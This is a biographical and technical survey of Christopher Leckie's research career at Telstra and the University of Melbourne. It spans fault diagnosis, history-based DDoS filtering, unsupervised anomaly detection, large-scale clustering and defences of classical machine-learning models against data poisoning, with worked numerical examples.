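# Christopher Leckie: from telecommunications research to a professorship at the University of Melbourne

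## Education, telecommunications research and the move to Melbourne

Christopher Leckie is a computer scientist and professor in the School of Computing and Information Systems at the University of Melbourne. He works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn their behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of following rules written out in full by a programmer. Much of his research concerns clustering, which sorts data into groups of similar items without predefined groups, and anomaly detection, which finds data points or events that do not fit the normal pattern, usually without labelled examples of anomalies. He also works on adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks by people who adapt to the learning systems they target, and defences against those attacks.

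This work is relevant to how far people can rely on AI. A program that has learned from past data works well while new data resembles the old. New data can differ by accident, such as when a sensor fails or a network changes, or because someone intends it to. Leckie encountered both accidental and deliberate changes early, in telecommunications, where cables fail and attackers flood servers.

### Career

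The University of Melbourne's profile *Prof Christopher Leckie* lists three degrees from Monash University, without dates: a bachelor's degree, a bachelor's degree with honours and a doctorate. An unofficial page, AcademicJobs' *Christopher Leckie*, dates his BSc to 1985 and his PhD in computer science to 1992, and also lists a first-class honours degree in electrical and computer systems engineering. That page is the only source for these dates and for his post as Principal Research Scientist at Telstra Research Laboratories, the research arm of the Australian telephone company, although his papers from the later 1990s, on faults in telecommunications networks, fit that post well.

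Leckie probably joined the University of Melbourne in 2000. AcademicJobs gives that year, but its wording implies that he has been a full professor ever since, and the university's profile does not say when he was promoted. His publications are consistent with a change of job around then. The csauthors.net bibliography *Christopher Leckie*, a machine-made list, has no papers for 2000 or 2001, and its 2002 papers are largely about attacks on computer networks.

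At Melbourne he won an Excellence in Teaching Award from the Department of Computer Science and Software Engineering in 2003. In 2005 the Faculty of Engineering gave him an Excellence in Teaching Award and the Kelvin Medal for Teaching. (AcademicJobs dates the faculty award to 2004, but the university's date is preferable.) He is also a chief investigator at the Melbourne node of the Australian Research Council's Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, according to the centre's profile of him. The university dates the centre's grant to 2020.

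The university credits Leckie with 391 scholarly works and 49 projects, while csauthors.net lists at least 333 papers between 1991 and 2025. Nearly all of them have co-authors, so the totals don't show how much Leckie himself contributed.

### Learning search control rules

His first papers were about planning. A classical planning program starts with a description of the world, a goal, and a set of actions, each with its effects and the conditions it requires. The program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million possible six-step sequences, and the program spends most of its time on sequences that don't reach the goal.

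A search control rule reduces this waste by specifying which choice the program should try first or which it should drop. In a toy problem, for example, a robot arm must build a tower with block A on block B and block B on block C, starting with all three blocks on the table. If the program puts A on B first, it must lift A off again before it can move B. A useful rule would be to achieve "Y on Z" first whenever the goals include both "X on Y" and "Y on Z". The planner can solve the same problems without the rule, but the rule helps it avoid a dead end each time this pattern comes up.

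When Leckie began, the usual way to obtain such rules was explanation-based learning. A program using this method takes a single example, uses its knowledge of the domain to work out why a choice succeeded or failed, and turns the explanation into a general rule. *Explanation-based learning*, an article on the method as used in the PRODIGY planning system, calls it analytical and knowledge-intensive, and contrasts it with inductive methods, which look for what many examples have in common.

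Leckie and Ingrid Zukerman took the inductive approach. They presented the idea at a machine-learning workshop in *Learning Search Control Rules for Planning* (Leckie and Zukerman, 1991) and at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in *An Inductive Approach to Learning Search Control Rules for Planning* (Leckie and Zukerman, 1993). The work probably grew out of Leckie's doctorate, since these dates fall on either side of his reported PhD year. *Inductive learning of search control rules for planning* (Leckie and Zukerman, 1998), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the full account. It described a system called Grasshopper and compared it in experiments with an existing explanation-based learner.

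They gave two reasons for preferring induction. First, an explanation-based learner needs a domain theory complete enough to explain every case and tractable enough to do so in reasonable time, while an inductive learner does not. Second, a learner that generalises from several examples at once may form more effective rules than one that uses a single case. In the block problem, an inductive program would collect many cases where the planner had to choose between goals, record which choices led straight to a solution, and look for a condition that separates the good choices from the bad.

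The second reason concerns a known weakness of the rival method. A rule takes up time even when it does not apply, because the planner must check its conditions at every decision. According to *Acquiring effective search control rules*, another article on PRODIGY, the cumulative benefits of a rule must outweigh the total time spent testing it. If a check takes one millisecond and the planner makes 10,000 decisions, checking the rule takes ten seconds. If the rule applies fifty times and saves a tenth of a second each time, it saves only five seconds, and the planner would have been faster without it. A long explanation of one example tends to yield a rule with many conditions to check, while a rule drawn from several examples can be shorter.

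However, induction is less reliable than deriving a rule from a correct explanation, which guarantees the rule. A pattern in past cases may be a coincidence, and an inductive learner has no theory with which to tell. This limitation also applies to nearly all of Leckie's later work in machine learning.

### Fault diagnosis in telephone networks

By 1996 he was publishing on fault diagnosis, a more practical kind of search. Steinder and Sethi (2004) explain in a review of the field that fault diagnosis is central to running a communication network because faults are unavoidable and operators of large networks cannot trace them all by hand.

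One approach was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. Zhao and Leckie (1996), in *The development of an interactive fault diagnosis expert system for telecommunication applications*, designed one around the way people report faults. A person describes one symptom at a time, in no predictable order, and the program has to wait for the next piece of information. Their system took a script of decision rules and automatically built from it a lattice, a network of linked states in which different routes can lead to the same point. The program then prompted the user and responded to each answer. If a caller reported a dead line, for example, it might ask whether other telephones in the building worked. If the caller instead volunteered that the line had crackled since the last storm, the program could use that information and continue from a different point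 in the lattice. A simple decision tree, which asks fixed questions in a fixed order, would handle such unprompted information badly. *An Interactive Fault-Diagnosis Expert-System for a Helpdesk Application* (Zhao and colleagues, 1996) describes a nearly identical design for a helpdesk.

Conversation with one caller is of limited use because a single network fault can produce many complaints at once. Leckie's next papers addressed the network as a whole. One of them, "Locating Faults in Tree-Structured Networks", appeared at the 1997 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. A tree-structured network branches outwards from one point, so a break near that point cuts off everything beyond it. For example, a main cable leaves a telephone exchange and splits into smaller cables, which split into lines to individual homes.

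A small example, with invented numbers, shows how a program can reason backwards from the complaints. A main cable feeds two cabinets, north and south, through a branch cable each, and each cabinet serves ten homes. Four homes report a dead line within an hour, all of them on the north cabinet. Suppose that any given line or cable fails on one day in a thousand, and that a customer with a dead line has an even chance of calling within the hour. The program can compare three explanations:

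- Four separate lines have failed. Four independent failures have a probability of one in a thousand multiplied by itself four times, or one in a trillion, before allowing for the chance that all four customers call.
- The branch cable to the north cabinet has failed. This needs one failure, plus the modest coincidence that six of the ten affected customers have not called yet. It comes out about 16 million times as likely as four separate faults.
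- The main cable has failed. This also needs only one failure, but then the ten southern homes are cut off too, and all ten have stayed silent. The chance of that is one half multiplied by itself ten times, or about one in a thousand, so this explanation is about a thousand times less likely than a fault in the northern branch.

The program sends the repair crew to the northern branch cable. It chose that cable based on which customers had complained and which had not, and it ranked one shared cause above several separate ones. Telephone companies were putting such programs into service at the time. *Localization of Troubles in Telephone Cable Networks* (Chen et al., 1996) described one such module, part of a larger system that the American company Pacific Bell had used statewide for more than nine months.

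In April 1997 Leckie also presented a different way of dividing the work. In *A Multi-Agent System for Distributed Fault Diagnosis*, Leckie, Senjen and colleagues (1997) proposed a multi-agent system, a set of programs that each handle part of a problem and exchange their findings. This is useful in a large network because no single program needs to receive every alarm. The programs must exchange enough information to piece together the fault, but sharing everything would burden the network with messages.

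Leckie continued to work on that question in Melbourne. Csauthors.net lists a 2002 paper, "Learning to Share Distributed Probabilistic Beliefs", and two from 2003 that apply belief sharing to denial-of-service attacks, where a person causes the trouble.

### Denial-of-service attacks and history-based filtering

A denial-of-service attack aims to keep legitimate users from a service, commonly by sending the target so much useless traffic that it has no capacity left for anyone else. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, the traffic comes from many machines at once. The attacker first takes control of poorly protected computers, often thousands of them, then has them all send traffic to the same victim. Such attacks hit Yahoo, eBay and Amazon in February 2000, the year Leckie reportedly came to Melbourne.

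Leckie studied the problem with Tao Peng and Kotagiri Ramamohanarao, both also at Melbourne. Their review, *Survey of Network-Based Defense Mechanisms Countering the DoS and DDoS Problems* (Peng, Leckie and Ramamohanarao, 2007), explains why the obvious defences fail. The attack relies on the volume of traffic, not its content, so the attacker can make each packet, a small unit of data, look like an ordinary request. No single source has to send a conspicuous amount. The result can resemble a flash crowd, in which many real users visit a site at once.

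The design of the internet makes matters worse. Every packet carries a source address, but routers do not check whether it is true, so an attacker can fake it. When a router sees an address for the first time, that does not prove the packet is fake, because packets may take any path to their destination and this one may have been rerouted around a congested link. Peng and colleagues attribute both problems to design choices that made the internet open and robust.

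Four years before the survey, Peng, Leckie and Ramamohanarao proposed their own defence in *Protection from distributed denial of service attacks using history-based IP filtering* (2003). The router at the edge of the victim's network keeps a record of legitimate addresses that have appeared there before. It normally admits all traffic, but when it becomes overloaded, it uses the record to decide which packets to let in. The method relies on the fact that many of a site's visitors come back, while most of the machines in a large attack have never been there.

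The filter is a simple classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, here "admit" and "drop". Its training data is its record of past visitors. Peng's 2004 patent application, *System and process for managing network traffic* (Peng, 2005), describes two tests for deciding which addresses enter the record, based on the number of days on which an address has appeared and the number of packets it has sent. Peng tried thresholds of one, two and three days, and of four to nine packets. A strict threshold keeps out addresses that appeared once by chance, but it also excludes customers who visit only occasionally.

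The application also covers the step before filtering, which is noticing the attack. A detector that watches only the volume of traffic will confuse an attack with a busy afternoon. Peng's detector watches the share of addresses that are new, and adds up the excess over successive intervals. In the standard form of such a running total,

y(n) = max(0, y(n−1) + x(n) − a),

where x(n) is the share of new addresses in interval n and a is an allowance set somewhat above the normal share. If 2% of addresses are normally new and the allowance is 5%, the total stays at zero. If an attack pushes the share to 30%, the total climbs by 25 percentage points per interval, and an alarm set at 60 points sounds in the third. One odd interval does not set it off, but a lasting change soon does. Peng ran the detector on recorded traffic with attacks that added as few as 18 new addresses at a router near the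 victim, and as few as two at a router near the attacking machines, where there is less other traffic to hide them.

The 2003 paper reports experiments in which the filter was effective, and claims that, unlike other proposals, it works well when an attack comes from many sources. Methods that look for a few heavy senders do worst against such attacks. The claim is plausible for the attacks of the time, many of which used random fake addresses that were unlikely to be in the record.

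The scheme has two weaknesses. The first follows from its design, which cannot distinguish a genuine newcomer from an attacker. During an attack, a shop using this filter keeps its regular customers but turns away new ones. In a flash crowd, when most visitors may be new, the filter would shut out the people who caused the rush.

The second weakness is that an attacker who knows about the record can prepare for it. Machines under the attacker's control can send the site small numbers of ordinary-looking requests for a few days, until their addresses qualify. As a partial solution, Peng's application describes how the system can send a challenge to an address and wait for a proper reply before recording it. This stops fake addresses, because no reply comes, but it doesn't stop a hijacked home computer, which has a real address and can answer. The 2007 survey mentions an attack for which more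 than 300,000 such machines had been compromised, and notes that their controllers can update the software on them to defeat a particular defence. Corrupting the record in advance is an early, simple case of what researchers now call data poisoning, which Leckie later worked on directly.

Goldstein, Lampert and colleagues (2008) nevertheless took up the idea in *Bayes Optimal DDoS Mitigation by Adaptive History-Based IP Filtering*. They gave it a statistical foundation by deriving from a formal model the classifier that makes the best possible decision about each packet, and they built a practical version of that classifier. Leckie returned to the idea in 2009 as a co-author of a paper on protecting the servers that set up internet telephone calls.

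Leckie's share of the original scheme is unclear. Peng is the first author of both the 2003 paper and the survey, and the only inventor named on the patent application, so the main design was probably Peng's. The papers do not identify Peng as Leckie's student, and joint authorship does not prove that Leckie supervised the work.

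## Detecting anomalies without labelled examples

Leckie's programs for fault diagnosis and denial-of-service filtering could start from a definite clue, such as a customer's complaint or a list of past visitors. Someone looking for break-ins often has no such clue. A company may record millions of connections to its network without labelling the hostile ones. Much of Leckie's work since 2004 deals with finding the abnormal records in such data.

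### Network intrusions

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Network Intrusion Detection Using Clusters* (Leung and Leckie, 2005) begins with the weaknesses of existing methods. Signature-based systems compare traffic with patterns that experts have written for known attacks, so they miss new ones. Programs that learn from labelled attacks also miss new attacks, and the labels are expensive. A detector that learns only from normal traffic can notice new attacks, but its training data must be free of intrusions, because it will learn to treat any intrusion in that data as normal.

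Leung and Leckie used unlabelled traffic and put two assumptions in place of the labels: most connections are normal, and attacks differ statistically from normal connections. If both hold, normal connections form dense clusters and attacks lie outside them. Their algorithm, fpMAFIA, looks for the clusters in five steps:

1. It divides the range of each feature, such as the length of a connection, into intervals. It merges neighbouring intervals that hold similar numbers of points.
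2. It keeps the dense intervals. An interval of width a is dense if it holds at least αaN/D points, where N is the number of points in the data and D is the full range of the feature. With α set to 1.5, a dense interval holds at least one and a half times as many points as an even spread would put there.
3. It describes each connection by the dense intervals it falls into, and stores these descriptions in a tree. Connections with the same description share a branch.
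4. It keeps a combination of intervals as a cluster if the combination holds more than a chosen share of the data.
5. It removes duplicate clusters and flags every connection that lies outside all the clusters that remain.

The paper illustrates this with 34 points on a grid that runs from 0 to 17 in both directions. The strip from x = 3 to x = 5 is three units wide, so it needs 1.5 × 3 × 34/17 = 9 points to count as dense, and it holds 19. The algorithm finds one more dense strip along x and three along y. With the minimum share set at 15%, or 5.1 points, three combinations of strips qualify as clusters. The point (7, 9) lies in no dense strip, so the algorithm flags it. It also flags (11, 14), whose coordinates are each common but rarely occur together.

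Suppose an attacker floods the network with 20 identical connections at (7, 9), bringing the total to 54. A strip one unit wide now needs about 4.8 points to be dense, and the strips at x = 7 and y = 9 hold 21 each. Their combination exceeds the 15% share, so the attack becomes a cluster and counts as normal. The flood also raises the threshold for every other strip. One of the original clusters lies where x is between 10 and 12 and y is between 11 and 13. Each of those two strips now needs about 14 points but holds only ten, so the algorithm flags the ordinary connections there as anomalies.

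Leung and Leckie acknowledged that floods break their first assumption, and they prepared their data accordingly. They used KDD Cup 1999, a standard dataset of traffic from a simulated military network that MIT Lincoln Labs had attacked. Each record has 41 features. They removed most of the attacks from the training data, which left about a million records. From the test data they removed two kinds of flood, smurf and neptune, which made up just over 71% of the records, on the grounds that other tools detect them easily. They tested on the remaining 80,000 or so records, so the results apply only to traffic without big floods.

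The detector's accuracy was moderate. Leung and Leckie measured it by the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. fpMAFIA scored 0.867, while four earlier methods had scored between 0.895 and 0.973. The comparison is uneven because three of those methods had been tested mainly on attacks from their own training data. Oldmeadow, Ravinutala and Leckie (2004) achieved the best score in *Adaptive clustering for network intrusion detection*. Their clusters could change as traffic changed, and they had weighted the features by hand to catch some denial-of-service attacks.

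The main problem was false alarms, which matter more when attacks are rare. If one connection in 100 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but flags 10% of normal connections, 11 out of 12 alarms are false. Leung and Leckie traced part of the problem to the clusters. Whatever minimum share they chose, the algorithm found only one cluster, made up of connections with identical values for features such as failed logins.

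However, the algorithm was fast for its time, processing a million records on one PC in under 11 minutes. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of features in the worst case, but the base of that growth was only about 1.32 in practice. For 41 features, this gives a term of roughly 116,000, which is small compared with a million records.

### Sensor networks

Leckie also worked on anomaly detection in wireless sensor networks with Marimuthu Palaniswami, an electrical engineer at Melbourne, and Sutharshan Rajasegarar. These networks consist of small, usually battery-powered devices, or nodes, that measure conditions such as temperature and send their readings by radio. An odd reading may come from a broken sensor, an intruder or a real event. The simplest way to find out which is to collect all the readings in one place and compare them, but radio transmission uses a lot of energy,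 and nodes that relay other nodes' messages run down even faster.

In *Distributed anomaly detection in wireless sensor networks*, Rajasegarar, Leckie and colleagues (2006) moved most of the processing to the nodes. Each node clusters its own readings, merges similar clusters and sends on only a description of them. They tested the scheme in a simulation with data from a sensor network on Great Duck Island, off the coast of Maine.

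A description can be very short. A hundred paired readings of temperature and humidity contain 200 numbers, but a circle around them can be described with three, two for its centre and one for its radius. With more than two kinds of measurement, the circle becomes a sphere or its higher-dimensional equivalent, a hypersphere.

The group next tried one-class support vector machines, which learn a boundary around normal data and flag whatever falls outside it. *Quarter sphere based distributed anomaly detection in wireless sensor networks* (Rajasegarar, Leckie and colleagues, 2007) uses a spherical boundary with its centre fixed in advance, so the method has to find only the radius.

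A sphere fits badly when measurements move together. Suppose that humidity falls whenever temperature rises. A hot, humid reading may then be very unusual even though neither value is extreme, and a circle wide enough for the normal readings may include it. A tilted ellipse can leave it out. The usual way to write such a boundary is

(x − c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − c) ≤ r²,

where x is a reading, c is the centre, S records how the measurements vary together, and r sets the size. For two measurements, the ellipse takes five numbers instead of the circle's three. Moshtaghi, Rajasegarar and colleagues (2009), in *Anomaly detection by clustering ellipsoids in wireless sensor networks*, had each sensor learn an ellipse and then clustered the ellipses from the whole network. This second step can reveal a sensor that is consistently wrong. Its readings agree with each other, so the sensor cannot detect the fault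 alone, but its ellipse will lie apart from the rest.

Rajasegarar, Leckie and colleagues (2010), in *Centered hyperspherical and hyperellipsoidal one-class support vector machines for anomaly detection*, found that their elliptical support vector machine was flexible but hard to divide among nodes, and proposed a second method for distributed use. Rajasegarar, Leckie and Palaniswami (2014), in *Hyperspherical cluster based distributed anomaly detection in wireless sensor networks*, later ran the sphere-based clustering on real sensors as well as on recorded and artificial data. They reported that its accuracy was comparable to a central system that received every reading, with significantly less communication.

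### Seeing and counting clusters

Many clustering programs require the user to specify the number of clusters in advance. James Bezdek, a mathematician known for his work on fuzzy clustering and a frequent co-author of the sensor papers, had developed a way to judge the number by eye, called VAT (visual assessment of tendency). VAT puts the distances between every pair of objects in a table, then reorders the table so that similar objects are next to each other. It displays the result as an image in which short distances are dark. Each dark block along the diagonal suggests a cluster.

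The picture can be unclear when clusters are long or irregular. The improved version, iVAT, considers routes between two objects that pass through other objects. It finds the route whose longest hop is shortest, and uses the length of that hop in place of the direct distance. If points lie at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 on a line, the points 1 and 5 are four units apart, but the route between them needs no hop longer than one. Any route to 10 needs a hop of at least five. The first five points therefore form one dark block, and the sixth stands apart. Havens and Bezdek's *An Efficient Formulation of the Improved Visual Assessment of Cluster Tendency* reduced the work for N objects from the order of N³ steps to N², or from about a billion steps to a million for a thousand objects.

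Leckie, Bezdek and others applied these images to the ellipses from sensor networks. Bezdek, Rajasegarar and colleagues used readings from one node on Heron Island, on the Great Barrier Reef, between 21 February and 22 March 2009. Cyclone Hamish on 9 March gave them a known event to compare with the results. They summarised the readings as ellipses, made an image of the differences between the ellipses, and extracted clusters with single linkage, a method that joins the closest groups first.

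Even N² steps are too many for millions of records, so Kumar, Bezdek and colleagues (2015) applied the method to a sample in *A hybrid approach to clustering big data*. Their clusiVAT algorithm estimates the number of clusters from the image, groups the sample into clusters, and gives every other record the label of its nearest representative. On 4,292,637 records of the KDD data, it recovered 97% of the correct labels in 76 seconds. The speed is impressive, but the result is weak evidence about rare attacks. Floods dominate the KDD data, so an algorithm could match 97% of the labels and still miss most of the rarer intrusions.

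### Fuzzy clustering for very large data

Bezdek and Leckie also worked on fuzzy c-means, a clustering method that lets an object belong partly to several clusters. It looks for cluster centres vᵢ and memberships uᵢⱼ that minimise

J(U, V) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢⱼ)ᵐ ‖xⱼ − vᵢ‖²,

where xⱼ is object j, uᵢⱼ is its degree of membership in cluster i, and the memberships of each object add up to one. The exponent m, which must exceed one, controls how much the clusters overlap. The algorithm starts with guessed centres, calculates the memberships, moves each centre to the weighted average of its objects, and repeats until the centres barely move. With m = 2, an object twice as far from one centre as from another has memberships of 0.2 and 0.8.

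The standard fuzzy c-means algorithm needs all the data in memory. *Fuzzy c-Means Algorithms for Very Large Data* (Havens, Bezdek and colleagues, 2012) compares several ways to avoid this. The simplest clusters a random sample and then calculates memberships for the rest of the data. A single-pass version reads the data in chunks, reduces each chunk to its cluster centres, weights them by the number of objects they represent, and adds them to the next chunk. A third version clusters the chunks separately and then clusters the resulting centres.

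For the largest test, they generated 5 billion objects in three well-separated groups. The standard algorithm would have needed nearly 300 gigabytes of memory. The single-pass version found virtually the same centres in every run, even with chunks of only about 3 megabytes. Random sampling was much faster but less accurate at that size. On brain scans of about 4 million pixels each, a version that first grouped pixels by brightness ran over 100 times as fast as the standard algorithm and produced the same clusters.

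These results show how closely the shortcuts match the standard algorithm, but not whether its clusters are meaningful. On a collection of handwritten digits, all the versions that worked directly on the pixel values, including the standard one, produced clusters that matched the ten digits only slightly better than chance. Havens and colleagues argued that it is unfair to judge clustering as if it were classification, because its purpose is to find groups in the data, which need not match the labels people have chosen.

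A biographical note printed with the paper confirms Leckie's degree dates and his move to Melbourne in 2000. According to the note, he joined Telstra Research Laboratories in 1988, four years before he received his doctorate. It lists him as an associate professor in 2012, so he became a full professor later than the AcademicJobs page implies.

### Deep learning and one-class boundaries

By 2015 Leckie was working with Sarah Erfani, also at Melbourne, on one-class support vector machines for larger and more complex data. The standard form of the method solves the problem

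minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here w and ρ set the direction and position of the boundary, n is the number of training records, and ξᵢ measures how far record i falls on the wrong side. The setting ν limits the share of training records that can fall outside the boundary, so the training data can include some unlabelled anomalies. The function φ transforms the data so that a flat boundary in the new space can correspond to a curved one in the original.

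The usual way to handle φ is to compare every pair of training records, which for 100,000 records gives a table of 10 billion entries. Erfani, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2015), in *R1SVM*, avoided the table by passing each record through a set of random nonlinear functions and fitting a flat boundary to the results. They reported that their method was at least as accurate as the traditional one and a deep autoencoder, and about 100 times as fast to train and test. A deep autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress and rebuild normal data, so a poor reconstruction suggests an anomaly.

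In *High-dimensional and large-scale anomaly detection using a linear one-class SVM*, Erfani, Rajasegarar and colleagues (2016) addressed a further problem, that irrelevant features can hide an anomaly. Suppose all features vary independently in a bell curve, and one record lies five standard deviations from the average on a single feature. With two features, about two normal records in a million lie as far from the centre as this one typically does. With 100, about one in 20 does, because small deviations on the other 99 features add up. A detector that measures distance from the centre could not then reliably pick out the anomaly.

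They compressed the data before drawing the boundary, using a deep belief network, a stack of simple neural networks trained one layer at a time without labels. The first layer learns features from which it can approximately reproduce the raw data. The second does the same with the output of the first, and so on. The top layer describes each record with a smaller set of features, which a one-class support vector machine uses to draw the boundary. Because the network has already transformed the data nonlinearly, a linear boundary is enough. To test a new record, the system passes it through the network and calculates one weighted sum.

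Erfani and colleagues reported that this hybrid was about as accurate as a deep autoencoder, while training took a third of the time and testing a thousandth. This was a strong result in 2016, when deep autoencoders were a leading method for such data. However, the hybrid's network learns to compress the data before the boundary is drawn, so it may discard a detail that would have exposed an anomaly. Nguyen and Vien (2018), in *Scalable and Interpretable One-class SVMs with Deep Learning and Random Fourier features*, criticised earlier work for separating these two steps. They trained an autoencoder and a one-class support vector machine together, so that learning the boundary could influence how the data was compressed.

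### Abnormal sequences of decisions

A more recent project concerns behaviour over time, such as a taxi driver taking a detour to raise the fare. Each turn may look reasonable, so a detector has to consider the whole route. Leckie had already worked on abnormal routes with Bezdek and others in *A Visual-Numeric Approach to Clustering and Anomaly Detection for Trajectory Data* (Kumar, Bezdek and colleagues), which extended the iVAT and clusiVAT methods. *OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) instead had a program learn how normal drivers make decisions. The journal *Pattern Recognition* published this paper in 2025.

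The program trains a neural network to predict what a normal driver would do next. The network scores every possible action in each situation, and the program uses these scores to calculate two measures for a stretch of the route. "Action optimality" adds up the gaps between the best action's score and the score of the action the driver took. "Sequential association" measures whether the driver's position keeps improving over time, as it should when someone is heading for a destination, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means steady improvement. The program then draws a boundary around the values that normal routes produce.

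Wang and colleagues tested OIL-AD on taxi routes in Chengdu, ship routes in Bass Strait and a simulated moon lander. They created the anomalies by adding detours or random disturbances to normal routes. The table gives F1 scores for the taxis and ships. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found. A perfect score is 100.

| Test | One-class SVM on raw data | Sequence autoencoder | One-class SVM on OIL-AD's two measures | OIL-AD |
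|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis, detours | 62.2 | 62.8 | 74.1 | 80.4 |
| Taxis, random moves | 38.7 | 24.8 | 76.3 | 80.4 |
| Ships, detours | 18.8 | 31.3 | 24.7 | 39.6 |
| Ships, noisy readings | 16.9 | 23.1 | 29.8 | 45.5 |

The one-class support vector machine (SVM) did better in every test with the two measures than with raw data, and its score on random taxi moves almost doubled. This supports the 2016 paper's idea that a simple boundary can work well once the data has a suitable form.

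The ships were much harder because they have many destinations and no roads to follow, and fewer than a third of OIL-AD's alarms for them were correct. The method is called unsupervised, but it still depends on prior knowledge. It trains only on normal routes, the kind of clean data that Leung and Leckie had called very hard to obtain in network security. Wang and colleagues also tuned every method's settings for the best F1 score, which they could calculate only because they knew which routes were anomalous.

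## Defending learning systems against adversaries

An anomaly detector works less well once people know about it. A taxi driver who learns that a program looks for long detours can take several short ones instead. If the program regularly retrains on recent trips, the driver can also lengthen the route a little each week until the program classifies the long route as normal. The filter that Peng, Leckie and Ramamohanarao designed against denial-of-service attacks had the same weakness, since attackers could get their machines onto its list of past visitors before attacking.

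Adversarial machine learning deals with opponents who attack learning systems. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) described it as an emerging field. One of the group, Benjamin Rubinstein, was later a colleague of Leckie's at Melbourne. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with training data so that the trained model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a trained model get it wrong. A spammer could poison a mail filter by marking junk as legitimate while the filter is learning, or try to fool a trained filter by misspelling a few words in each message.

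Leckie has worked on attacks as well as defences. Csauthors.net lists *AdvFlow* (2020) and *GreedyPixel* (2025), both about creating adversarial examples without access to the model's internals.

### Attack and defence as a game

Attackers, unlike the data in an ordinary machine-learning problem, react to the choice of model, so researchers often treat the contest with them as a game in which each side's best move depends on the other's. Leckie took this approach in "Large-scale strategic games and adversarial machine learning" (2016), which he wrote with Rubinstein and Tansu Alpcan, an electrical engineer at Melbourne. Large systems such as communication networks and smart electricity grids motivated the paper.

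An invented example shows how this can change the choice of defence. Filter A misses 2% of attacks at first, but 30% once attackers have studied it. Filter B misses 5% at first and 9% after attackers adapt. Filter A looks better on past data, but a defender who expects attackers to respond should choose B. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before replying.

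The University of Melbourne lists the 2016 paper under a project on the security of learning systems that ran from 2015 to 2018. The project's aim was to build software that tests a model by searching for the most damaging changes to its inputs or training data. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, recommended $98,532 for the project. The institute's grant page, *Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), lists only Rubinstein as an investigator, so Leckie's documented connection to the project is the paper.

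The Australian Department of Defence supported another project, Adversarial Machine Learning for Cyber, which ran from 2017 to 2023. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Cyber-Security*, the scoping study by Abraham, de Vel and Montague, names teams from the University of Melbourne, Swinburne University and Data61, part of Australia's national science agency. Tamas Abraham, of the Defence Science and Technology Group, later wrote a paper on poisoned data with Leckie and others.

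### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Much of Leckie's work on poisoning uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an estimate of how many dimensions the data fills around a point. This number can be far smaller than the number of features. For example, points on a sheet of paper in a room have three coordinates but fill only two dimensions.

One way to find the dimension is to see how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours, the data lies along a line. If the number quadruples, the data fills a surface. The mathematician Michael Houle's formal definition applies this idea to a very small radius:

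LID = lim (r→0) r·F′(r)/F(r),

where F(r) is the probability that another point lies within distance r. In practice, a program estimates LID from the distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

LID = −[(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/r_k)]⁻¹.

Suppose the four nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The logarithms are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0, with an average of −0.59, so the LID is about 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the average is only −0.08 and the LID is about 12.5. The second point has no close neighbours but several at almost the same distance, much as a point above the sheet of paper would.

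The LID depends only on the ratios between the distances. Multiplying every distance by ten leaves it unchanged, so a remote point does not necessarily have a high LID.

Erfani and James Bailey, also at Melbourne, helped bring this measure into adversarial machine learning. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018), they worked with Houle and others to detect adversarial examples using LID, and found that altered images tend to lie in regions of high LID. Leckie, who was not an author of that paper, took up the idea with Erfani, Alpcan and Sandamal Weerasinghe, then a student at Melbourne. They applied it mainly to poisoned training data. In *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), they and Rubinstein also studied why LID can reveal an altered input.

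### Protecting models from poisoned data

The group's work on poisoning began with support vector machines. A standard support vector machine learns a boundary between two labelled classes, and an attacker can shift that boundary by changing the labels or feature values of training examples. The University of Melbourne lists a 2019 article on this problem among the highlights of Leckie's work.

The group brought in LID the following year. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave each training example a weight, so that suspicious examples would have less influence. Their support vector machine minimises

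½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ βᵢξᵢ,

where w and ξᵢ have the same roles as in the one-class version, C sets the overall penalty for examples that fit badly, and βᵢ is the weight of example i.

A false label is hard to detect with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because changing the label does not change the example's position. The group therefore calculated two LID values for each example, one from neighbours with the same label and one from neighbours with the other label, and used their ratio. Instead of ordinary distance, they used one based on the support vector machine's transformation of the data, which separates the two classes more clearly. If the ratio was more typical of attacked examples than of clean ones, they reduced the example's weight, to as little as 0.1.

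In tests with up to 30% of the training data under attack, the defence reduced classification errors by 10% on average. However, using it requires knowing what values attacked examples usually have. The group used the real attacked and clean examples for this, which an actual defender could not do. They suggested simulating an attack or asking an expert to label some examples, but a simulation may not match the real attack.

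Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, found a way around this requirement for regression, which predicts a number such as a house price. They compared each example with its surroundings:

N-LID(x) = (average LID of x's k nearest neighbours) / LID(x).

One poisoned example had a ratio of 2.89, so its neighbours' LID was on average almost three times its own. It stood out because its LID was unusually low for its neighbourhood, whereas the altered images had stood out because their LID was high. A single LID threshold would therefore not work for every kind of attack.

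The version that needs no knowledge of the attack rescales the ratios to a value v between 0 and 1 and sets each weight to

β = 1 − √(2v − v²).

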